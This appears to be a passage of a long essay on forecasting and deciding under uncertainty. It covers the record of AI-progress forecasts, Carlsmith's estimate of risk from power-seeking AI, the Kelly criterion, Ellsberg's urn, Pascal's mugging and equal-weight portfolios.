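People who criticize these forecasts often confuse being too low with being badly calibrated. A forecaster can guess low every time and still be well calibrated if her ranges are wide enough to contain the results. Three of the results that Todd formally forecast fell inside his ranges, and two fell outside because progress was faster than the ranges allowed. If he meant each range to have an 80% chance of containing the result, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would miss at least two of the five about 26% of the time. Similarly, *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gave an 80% chance that AI would still be unable to play a game like Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old by the end of the year. This proved wrong by the summer, but one in five forecasts made with 80% confidence should fail.

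The superforecasters' record on the four AI tests is harder to excuse. If the four results were independent, multiplying their forecasts gives a probability of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. But the results were related, since the same improvements in AI contributed to all of them. In the extreme case, where the other three were certain to happen if AI won olympiad gold, the joint probability would be the 2.3% they gave to olympiad gold, or 1 in 43. The experts' equivalent figures are 1 in 500 and 1 in 12.

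The results therefore favour the experts' view of AI progress by 65:1 if the questions were independent and by less than 4:1 if they amounted to one question asked four times. The true figure is in between, probably nearer the lower end. The institute picked these questions because they were surprising, which further weakens them as evidence.

Statisticians have a formula for this loss of information. If n results have an average correlation of ρ, their average tells a forecaster about as much as

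n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent results would. Twenty AI benchmarks with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.9. A scorecard with twenty misses on it may therefore contain little more than the single discovery that AI improved faster than expected.

A second surprise is stronger evidence if forecasters have had time to learn from the first. The tournament participants' forecasts were too low in 2022, the surveyed researchers' forecasts were too low in 2024, and in spring 2026 AI progress nearly overtook the panel's December forecast within weeks. These rounds are related because they all concern the same technology, but the later forecasters knew about the earlier misses and could have raised their estimates. Each new miss therefore makes it harder to blame a single error for all of them.

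### Carlsmith's estimate

Faster progress doesn't translate directly into a higher risk of disaster. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then working at Open Philanthropy, separated the two in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which he first circulated in 2021. He considered AI systems that are highly capable, make plans, and understand the world well enough to see what power would gain them. He then gave a probability to each of six claims about the period up to 2070, assuming in each case that the earlier ones were true:

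1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable (65%).
2. People have strong incentives to build and use them (80%).
3. Making systems that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than making ones that will but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of the systems in use do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. This grows until humanity permanently loses control (40%).
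6. The loss of control is an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product is about 5%. In 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his estimate to more than 10%.

Carlsmith's answer is very sensitive to his inputs. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five probabilities gives 12%, and subtracting ten gives 1.8%. He couldn't have defended any of them to within ten points, and reviewers invited by Open Philanthropy gave totals from far below 1% to more than 75%. Some critics thought the format itself pushes the answer down, which is the multiple-stage fallacy again. Carlsmith took the right precaution by making each probability conditional on the earlier claims, but a person may still not properly imagine a world in which four alarming things have already happened.

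The list is more useful for seeing which estimates a piece of news should change. The surprises in Todd's scorecard bear mainly on the first claim. If they raised its probability from 65% to 95% and nothing else changed, the total would rise from 5.1% to 7.5%. Even certainty about the first claim would raise the total only to 7.9%. To reach 10% or more, a person must also assign higher probabilities to the later claims, perhaps because rapid progress leaves less time to make the systems safe.

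In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 2% chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. Based on these estimates, someone who treats slow and rapid progress as the only two possibilities and considers rapid progress 20% likely should put the risk at 3.6%. If she should have considered rapid progress 60% likely, the risk becomes 6.8%.

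### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not use such figures at all. To convince a sceptic that her estimate is right, a forecaster would need more than her own judgement. But they argue that she has no reference class, because no past case resembles extinction through AI, and no well-tested theory for calculating the risk, like the one astronomers use for the paths of asteroids. They think a government should not impose burdens on people because of a judgement that those people can reasonably reject.

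They add that a good record on ordinary questions is weak evidence of skill with very unlikely events. The arithmetic of scoring rules supports this. If an event has a 0.1% chance and a forecaster always says 1%, she is wrong by a factor of ten, but this adds only 0.00008 to her expected Brier score. She would need about a thousand such questions to expect the event to occur once. A superforecaster could have exaggerated or dismissed every small risk for years without anyone noticing.

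Scott Alexander had defended the opposite view a few months earlier in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He argued that skilled forecasters have done well on many one-off events for which nobody had a model, so their probability for another one-off event deserves some weight. This is a good argument about next year's elections and wars, but it is much weaker for extinction, because the tournament found no link between people's short-run accuracy and their views on extinction. Forecasters' track records are also least informative for small probabilities.

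Another reply is that a government that decides against regulating AI has also acted on a view of the risk, and citizens can't dispute that view if nobody has stated it. With Carlsmith's six claims, a critic can at least see where to object. But Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the overall estimates. When two well-informed groups differ sixfold after four months of argument, and changing the form of the question can change the public's answers by a factor of a million, nobody should treat 6% as a measurement. The comparison between slow and rapid progress may be more trustworthy than either figure, because a general tendency to exaggerate risk would affect both.

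### Disagreement in late 2026

Much new evidence about AI has appeared since 2022, but informed people still disagree. According to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's summary of a METR report from November 2026, Anthropic was making progress on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, and most of the speed-up probably came from the company's heavy use of AI in its own research. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) cites this and the results in mathematics as reasons for a change of mind. Earlier in the year, Patel thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away, but now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030.

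The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote *AI 2027*, revised its forecasts further. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate from METR's report that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of so large an effect by November was under 4% in even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model. They now put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every mental task by the end of 2027 at between 35% and 65%.

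One of their methods was to keep the model and discard every simulated future that didn't fit METR's figure. This is correct Bayesian conditioning if the model is sound. But the result would have shifted the odds by at least ten to one toward a rival model that gave it a 40% chance, so it was also evidence that their model was wrong. They acknowledge this and list possible faults, but reach no firm conclusion. They also used several simpler methods, most of which pointed to 2027. This agreement is less reassuring than it seems, because several of those methods extend recent trends at the same company.

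Karthik Tadepalli, in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), drew a different lesson from the same report. Tadepalli had at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but came to think that Anthropic's growing supply of computing power for experiments might explain much of the acceleration. Anthropic staff had said in informal polls that AI made them up to 12 times faster. OpenAI researchers were asked how much of their team's computing power or staff they would give up to keep the latest AI, and Tadepalli calculated that their answers imply a factor of about 1.3.

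Tadepalli's other argument is that the report could only show how far AI can automate AI research. METR's figures provide no evidence about the next step, from automated AI research to AI that excels at everything else. People who expect superintelligence to take a long time mostly doubt that step, because they think progress there will have to wait for data from the outside world.

Shared evidence may not bring forecasters who disagree closer together. Suppose two forecasters both raise their probability that AI will automate AI research by 2029 from 40% to 80%. One thinks there is an 80% chance that automation would soon lead to superintelligence, and the other thinks there is a 20% chance. The first forecaster's probability that both steps will happen rises from 32% to 64%, and the second's rises from 8% to 16%. Both have updated correctly on the same facts, but the gap between them has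 doubled from 24 to 48 percentage points. Under Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, their opinions will eventually merge, but only after they see evidence that bears on the step they dispute.

Two researchers who met on Patel's podcast give different odds that an explosion of progress will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Patel reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) that Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind puts the chance at about 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it at more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. They disagree mainly about whether AI could improve itself enormously using a fixed supply of computing power and real-world data. Other well-informed people give a range of estimates around theirs. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Christiano, an AI safety researcher, as giving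 a 1 in 3 chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government could exist within a year.

The expert panel's median of 2050 looks like the other extreme. Part of the gap may be due to timing, because the panel answered in the spring, before METR's report and the Navier-Stokes proof, but timing doesn't explain all of it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argue that it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and that of *AI 2027*, and hard for someone committed to one worldview even to understand the other. People this far apart disagree about what the evidence means as well as how likely the outcome is, so the average of their probabilities won't represent a view that anyone has reasons for.

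Erdil and Kokotajlo will at least get an answer soon. If the explosion comes before 2029, it will favour Kokotajlo's forecast over Erdil's by about 2.5:1 or a little more. If it doesn't, and Kokotajlo's figure was 50%, the result will favour Erdil's forecast by 1.6:1. A listener who started with no preference between them would then be only 62% confident that Erdil was the better guide.

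## Acting on a probability that may be unreliable

Anyone who must decide before 2029 has to do so without knowing whether Erdil or Kokotajlo was right. The standard rule for acting on an uncertain forecast is to choose the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of the possible results, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a merchant can pay $50,000 to insure a $1 million cargo that a war would destroy. Her expected loss without insurance is $1 million times the probability of war, so she should buy the insurance if that probability is above 5%.

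An error in her probability costs her money only if her estimate and the true probability fall on opposite sides of 5%. If she believes 15% and the true chance is 6%, her forecast was poor but she was right to insure. If the true chance is 3%, she has paid $50,000 for cover with an expected payout of $30,000. The expected cost of a wrong decision is the amount at stake times the difference between the true probability and the threshold. She should therefore work out the threshold before she spends time refining her forecast.

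### How much to stake

Errors can cost much more when a person also chooses how much to stake. Suppose a gambler can bet repeatedly at even odds on events that she thinks have a 60% chance of happening. Each dollar she stakes has an expected profit of 20 cents, so she would maximise expected value by staking everything each time. After ten bets, her expected fortune would be 6.2 times what she started with, but she would have a 99.4% chance of being left with nothing.

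In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, proposed maximising the long-run growth rate of the gambler's money instead. If she stakes a fraction f of it on each bet and wins with probability p, then

growth per bet = p × ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − f)

The growth rate is highest when f = 2p − 1, so someone who believes she has a 60% chance of winning should stake 20% of her money. If she is right, her money grows by about 2% per bet, and after 100 bets she will typically have 7.5 times as much as she started with. If the true chance is 50%, she loses about 2% per bet and will typically have 13% of her money left after 100 bets. The table compares this stake with a 10% stake.

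| True chance of winning | Growth per bet, staking 20% | Growth per bet, staking 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 55% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| 50% | −2.0% | −0.5% |

Halving her stake gives up a quarter of the growth if her model is right and avoids three quarters of the loss if she has no advantage. Growth is roughly the stake times her advantage (2p − 1), minus half the square of the stake. Betting slightly less than the best stake therefore barely reduces growth, while betting twice the best stake eliminates it. She would bet twice the best stake by accident if she followed her model in full and her advantage were only half what she thinks.

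Bayes' rule can lead to the same caution. If she gives equal credence to her model and to a 50% chance, her overall probability is 55%, and the Kelly stake is 10%. But a smaller stake doesn't make a losing bet profitable. If the true chance is 45%, perhaps because the person offering the bet knows more than she does, her bankroll still shrinks by about 1.5% per bet over many bets.

Choosing the best-looking of many options makes an overestimate more likely. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a LessWrong essay, explains that the chosen option will usually disappoint, even if every estimate is unbiased. Suppose ten projects are all worth nothing, and the estimates of their value have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of $1 million. The best-looking project will appear to be worth about $1.5 million on average, because the chooser has picked the largest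 overestimate.

### Ellsberg's urn

In 1921, the American economist Frank Knight used "risk" for cases where people can calculate the chances, as in roulette, or find them from records. He used "uncertainty" for cases too unusual for either, such as when a merchant worried about war has to guess how likely it is. He argued that insurers can take over a business's risks, but its owners have to bear the uncertainty themselves and receive profit as their reward for doing so.

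In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described choices that show how strongly people feel this difference. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. One ball is drawn at random, and a correct bet on its color wins $100. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow".

No single set of probabilities fits both preferences. Red has a probability of 1/3, so the first preference implies that black has less than 1/3. "Black or yellow" has a probability of 2/3, so the second implies that "red or yellow" has less than 2/3. Yellow must then have less than 1/3, and black more than 1/3. These choices also violate Savage's sure-thing principle, because the two bets in each pair pay the same if the ball is yellow. Ellsberg reported that Savage himself had chosen this way.

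Bayesians reply that people who refuse to estimate a probability still have to choose. If the merchant doesn't insure, she is acting as though the chance of war were below 5%. This is true, but her choice doesn't imply any particular figure below 5%, and the choices people make at Ellsberg's urn don't fit any probability. The statistician Howard Raiffa had a better answer. If a person tosses a coin to decide whether to bet on black or yellow, the chance of winning is 1/3 whatever the mix of black and yellow, the same as for red. Someone who can choose between black and yellow this way therefore has no reason to pay extra to bet on red. But if someone else has picked black for them, and may have filled the urn too, it is sensible to prefer red.

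### Pascal's mugging

In Pascal's mugging, the trap that Alexander warned about, a stranger demands $5 and threatens to use magic powers to harm a vast number of people if you refuse. If you give the threat a one-in-a-trillion chance of being true and the stranger threatens a quadrillion people, the expected number of victims if you refuse is 1,000. If you lower the probability, the stranger can offset that by threatening more people. Karnofsky describes a milder form, "modesty probabilities", where people give 1% to something they consider almost impossible because they don't know how to justify a lower figure. Someone else can then multiply the 1% by an enormous stake.

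In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Karnofsky argued against treating a wild guess like a careful estimate. Someone who does this might let a child drown to avoid ruining a $1,000 suit, on a guess that spending $1,000 on medical research would save two lives.

Karnofsky thinks people should pull each estimate towards a prior, with rougher estimates pulled further. The website BeerAdvocate did this in its rankings by adding ten imaginary reviews at the site's average of 3.66 stars to each beer's real ones. A beer with three five-star reviews scored 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scored 4.70. The choice of ten was a judgement, and he recalls the rankings changing dramatically after the site lowered the number. Charities are harder to rank this way because nobody knows the average value of a donation.

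For the mugging, he measures the value of an action in units such that past experience suggests a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone then claims that an action is worth X, with an error that also has a standard deviation of X. If both distributions are normal, weighting by inverse variance, as in the earlier section on model error, gives

adjusted value = X / (X² + 1)

This is just under 1/X for large claims. A claim of 10 is therefore worth about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 about 0.001, so the mugger gains nothing by exaggerating. By contrast, anyone who gives every such claim a 0.01% chance of being right values a claim of 1,000 at 0.1 and a claim of a million at 100.

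The formula works because a normal prior makes extreme values almost impossible. With a fatter-tailed prior, the chance that an action is worth at least X might fall only with the square root of X, from 1% for 10,000 to 0.1% for a million. Multiplying each value by its chance gives 100 and 1,000, so larger claims again get more weight. Philanthropy may have tails like this, since a few projects have done far more good than the rest. Karnofsky's answer is convincing for a stranger who claims magic powers, but less so for a speculative project with some evidence behind it.

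### Sequence and cluster thinking

Three years later, Karnofsky made a less mathematical case for caution in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). In sequence thinking, a person builds one model, puts her best guess into each part and accepts the result. In cluster thinking, she considers the decision from several perspectives and limits the influence of any whose conclusions might easily change if she learned more.

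His example compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that does research to make space colonisation more likely. The sequence thinker halves her estimate for vaccines twice. She cuts her estimate for space research by 95% for speculative calculations, 75% for doubts about the organisation, 80% for expert opinion and 95% for the poor record of such charities. Together these cuts divide it by 8,000. Space research still ranks higher if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times that for vaccines, as it easily could be if she counts trillions of future lives.

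The cluster thinker treats the calculation as one weak point in favour of space research. She chooses vaccines because the vaccination charity seems better run, experts prefer it and similar charities have done well. She gives a fragile argument that one cause is 100,000 times as good as another no more weight than a fragile argument that it is ten times as good.

Karnofsky's strongest reason for this limit is that one wrong or missing step can ruin a long calculation. The economist Robin Hanson justified signing up for cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, by estimating that each of ten conditions was 50% to 80% likely. If the actual chance of one condition is 1 in 100,000, or if he left out an unlikely condition, the result is useless. Karnofsky also imagines a drunk person who calculates that jumping from a height has a high expected value. Any discount the person applies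 for being drunk comes from the same impaired mind, so a firm limit is safer.

Cluster thinking has weaknesses too. "Well run", "experts prefer it" and "similar charities have done well" may all reflect one good reputation, counted three times like the repeated clues in the dispute over COVID-19. People can also dismiss any unwelcome argument as fragile. Karnofsky admits that when he can't fault an argument, he sometimes replies, "I'm not placing much weight on it anyway", which gives the other person little to answer. He accepts that cluster thinking can encourage conformity, and says he was at first too slow to accept some ideas he now considers extremely important. He therefore recommends sequence thinking for exploring a question and cluster thinking for the final choice, and thinks the world is shorter of sequence thinking.

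### When to write down the numbers

Karnofsky finds explicit calculation most useful for an important, clearly defined decision where a single unit captures most of what matters and ordinary rules of thumb seem unreliable. In February 2021 he considered whether to visit two friends indoors. He put his chance of catching COVID-19 at 1 in 2,000 and the average harm from an infection at 80 days of life, so the visit would shorten his life by about an hour on average. Even if his estimate of the risk was three times too high or too low, the expected loss was between 20 minutes and three hours, which was enough to guide the decision.

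*Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset*, an essay on the blog The Violet Hour, argues for the stricter condition that probabilities should guide action only when a person already has a good enough picture of the possibilities. An experienced poker player can usefully calculate the probability that an opponent holds a certain hand, but someone who has never heard of cards should ask what the rules are before choosing the action with the highest expected value. The blogger also argues that arguments about ideal Bayesians don't establish when a person's picture is good enough.

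Before trusting a forecast of a distant event, the blogger looks for three things: a good record on near-term questions, an understanding of what makes those forecasts accurate, and reason to think that similar forces will shape the distant event. The blogger trusts forecasts of near-term wars, because leaders go to war for recurring reasons, but does not trust most forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

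The blogger also discusses the Future Fund, a charitable fund that depended on money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and ended when FTX collapsed in 2022. The economist Tyler Cowen argued that if people close to the fund couldn't see that its existence was threatened, they probably couldn't predict existential threats to humanity. Scott Alexander mocked this argument by imagining critics who stop trusting a climatologist's models because he didn't foresee a shooting in his own neighbourhood. The blogger replies that a climatologist has a detailed model of one subject, whereas the fund's supporters claimed a general ability to judge which dangers matter. The distinction is fair, but one missed fraud is weak evidence about that ability.

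The blogger takes seriously the objection that this condition is too strict, because people who must set priorities will rely on rough guesses about probability anyway and can reason better if they write them down. The record on AI progress supports both sides. The forecasts were unreliable, as the blogger suspected, but most were too low, so ignoring them would not have been safer.

### Equal shares

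Gerd Gigerenzer, a German psychologist, argues that simple rules often beat calculation when the probabilities are unknown. His favourite example is Harry Markowitz, who won a Nobel prize for a method of choosing investments that gives the highest expected return for a given level of risk. According to *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, a post on Jason Collins's blog, Gigerenzer points out that Markowitz split his own retirement money equally. His explanation is that the method is optimal when the risks are known, as in what Savage would have called a small world, but not necessarily in a real stock market.

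*1/N* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2006), a draft of a study published in 2009, compared 14 optimising models with dividing money equally among the available assets, using seven datasets. It judged each model on returns not used in that model's estimates. None consistently beat equal division on return relative to risk, value to a cautious investor or the amount of trading required. The 14 included Bayesian models designed to allow for errors in the estimates.

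DeMiguel and colleagues explain the result with an example of two assets that both return 8% a year and nearly always move together. The best choice is to put half the money in each. If an investor mistakenly estimates one return at 9%, Markowitz's method puts 635% of her money in that asset, funded by borrowing and selling an amount of the other worth 535% of her money. Because the method treats the estimated difference as certain, she invests too much in the asset, just as a gambler stakes too much when he mistakenly believes he has an advantage.

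They calculated that, with figures typical of American shares, Markowitz's basic method would need 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat equal division among 25 assets, and more than 6,000 months (500 years) among 50. Investors normally use five or ten years. A forecaster with only a dozen results for judging ten models has a similar problem, and may do better to weight the models equally than by their past accuracy.

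The study doesn't establish that equal division is best, and DeMiguel and colleagues say they use it only as a benchmark. Mark Kritzman and colleagues objected in 2010 that nobody would take the last few years' returns as a forecast. In February 2009, for example, doing so would have meant expecting shares to lose 5.66% a year. They found that optimising did better than equal division when they used longer records, or even made-up but plausible returns. Collins concludes from the later literature that neither side has settled the matter. Gelmini and Uberti (2024) repeated the tests with 20 more years of data in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*. More strategies beat equal division than before, but it was still hard to beat.

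Other researchers have explained why the rule does so well. Yuan and Zhou's *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive* (2023) proves that equal division approaches the best possible result as the number of assets grows, if a single common factor drives returns and the remaining risks average out. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026) gives an exact condition under which equal division also has the lowest possible risk, and finds that many real data sets come close to meeting it. Equal division therefore works because it suits the way shares behave, and it might do badly in other settings.

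Before dividing her money equally, an investor still has to decide what counts as one asset, just as a forecaster has to decide how to list hypotheses. With two bonds and three shares, she could put 50% into shares by dividing equally between the two types, or 60% by dividing equally among all five.

### Choices that work across many models

Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation developed robust decision making for long-range problems such as water supply in a changing climate. Analysts run each plan through hundreds or thousands of possible futures without first agreeing on their probabilities. For each future, they record the plan's regret, which is how much worse it does than the best plan for that future. They look for a plan with acceptable regret in most futures, identify the conditions in which it fails, and try to improve it.

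Suppose a shipping company has three plans for a route that a war would close. The table gives their costs in millions of dollars.

| Plan | No war | War |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the route | 0 | 100 |
| Abandon the route now | 20 | 20 |
| Keep it, but pay for the option to switch quickly | 6 | 30 |

Keeping the route has a regret of $80 million if war comes, and abandoning it has a regret of $20 million if war doesn't. The flexible plan's regret is at most $10 million, and it has the lowest expected cost for any probability of war between 8% and 58%. The careful analyst in an earlier section could only narrow the chance of an invasion to between 4% and 71%. Across that range, the flexible plan's expected cost is at most about $3 million higher than the best alternative's, so the company can act sensibly without settling on a probability.

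A Bayesian could have found the same plan by trying several probabilities and comparing expected costs. Lempert's approach has the advantage of directing attention to where each plan fails, which may prompt somebody to invent the flexible one. Analysts still have to judge what is likely. If they included an alien attack among the futures and gave it equal weight, they might spend heavily on preparing for it. They also can't test a plan against a future that nobody has imagined.

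A commenter on *EAs Should Use Less Bayesian Reasoning*, a post addressed to effective altruists, suggests making robust choices when an honest estimate of a probability could be anywhere from about one in a million to one half. Such a wide range doesn't give a single expected value, so the commenter would keep options open and build up skills and resources. Another reader doubts that even these choices are reliably good. For example, a government that keeps the option of building a dangerous weapon may provoke its rivals to build one.

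Robust methods and simple rules can also lead to the same choice. *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* (2026) describes a 2012 proof about an investor who prepares for the worst case within some distance of her best model. As that distance grows without limit, her best portfolio approaches an equal split among the assets.

### Whether simple rules are Bayesian after all

The simple rules can be interpreted as a form of Bayesian inference. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, studied rules for questions such as which of two football teams will win. "Tallying" means counting the clues that favour each team, such as league position and playing at home, and choosing the team with more. "Take-the-best" means using only the most reliable clue on which the teams differ. Both rules ignore most of the information, yet they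 sometimes predict better than a statistical model that uses all of it.

Parpart and colleagues proved that both rules are equivalent to Bayesian inference with an infinitely strong prior. For tallying, the prior specifies which way each clue points and puts its weight close to zero. As the prior gets stronger, the data have less effect on the weights, which in the limit become equal and tiny. The prediction depends only on which side has the larger total, so equal weights, however small, give the same answer as counting the clues. With a very weak prior, the model becomes ordinary regression, and the weights come almost entirely from the data.

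They then tested the intermediate priors on 20 data sets that earlier researchers had used to compare simple rules with regression. A medium-strength prior predicted best on all 20, whatever the size of the training sample. Parpart and colleagues conclude that simple rules do well because they approximate a suitable prior, and that giving information less weight is better than ignoring it.

The psychologists Bowers and Davis argue in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* that researchers can adjust priors, likelihoods and goals until almost any behaviour looks optimal, which makes Bayesian theories of the mind unfalsifiable. They exempt Bayesian statistics and decision theory, but their criticism seems to apply to anyone who answers every success of a simple rule by finding a prior that reproduces it. The equivalence proof can't help a forecaster choose between tallying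 and regression, since both are Bayesian models.

The result for medium-strength priors is different because the tests could have gone against them. It supports Bayesian methods for predictions where new cases resemble old ones, as they did in these tests. The argument that using all the information is always best also depends on a correctly specified model, which a forecaster facing a new kind of war can't assume they have. In the investment study, several Bayesian models with priors chosen in advance failed to beat dividing the money equally. An investor had to choose beforehand, so a defender's later explanation that the priors were wrong could not have helped.
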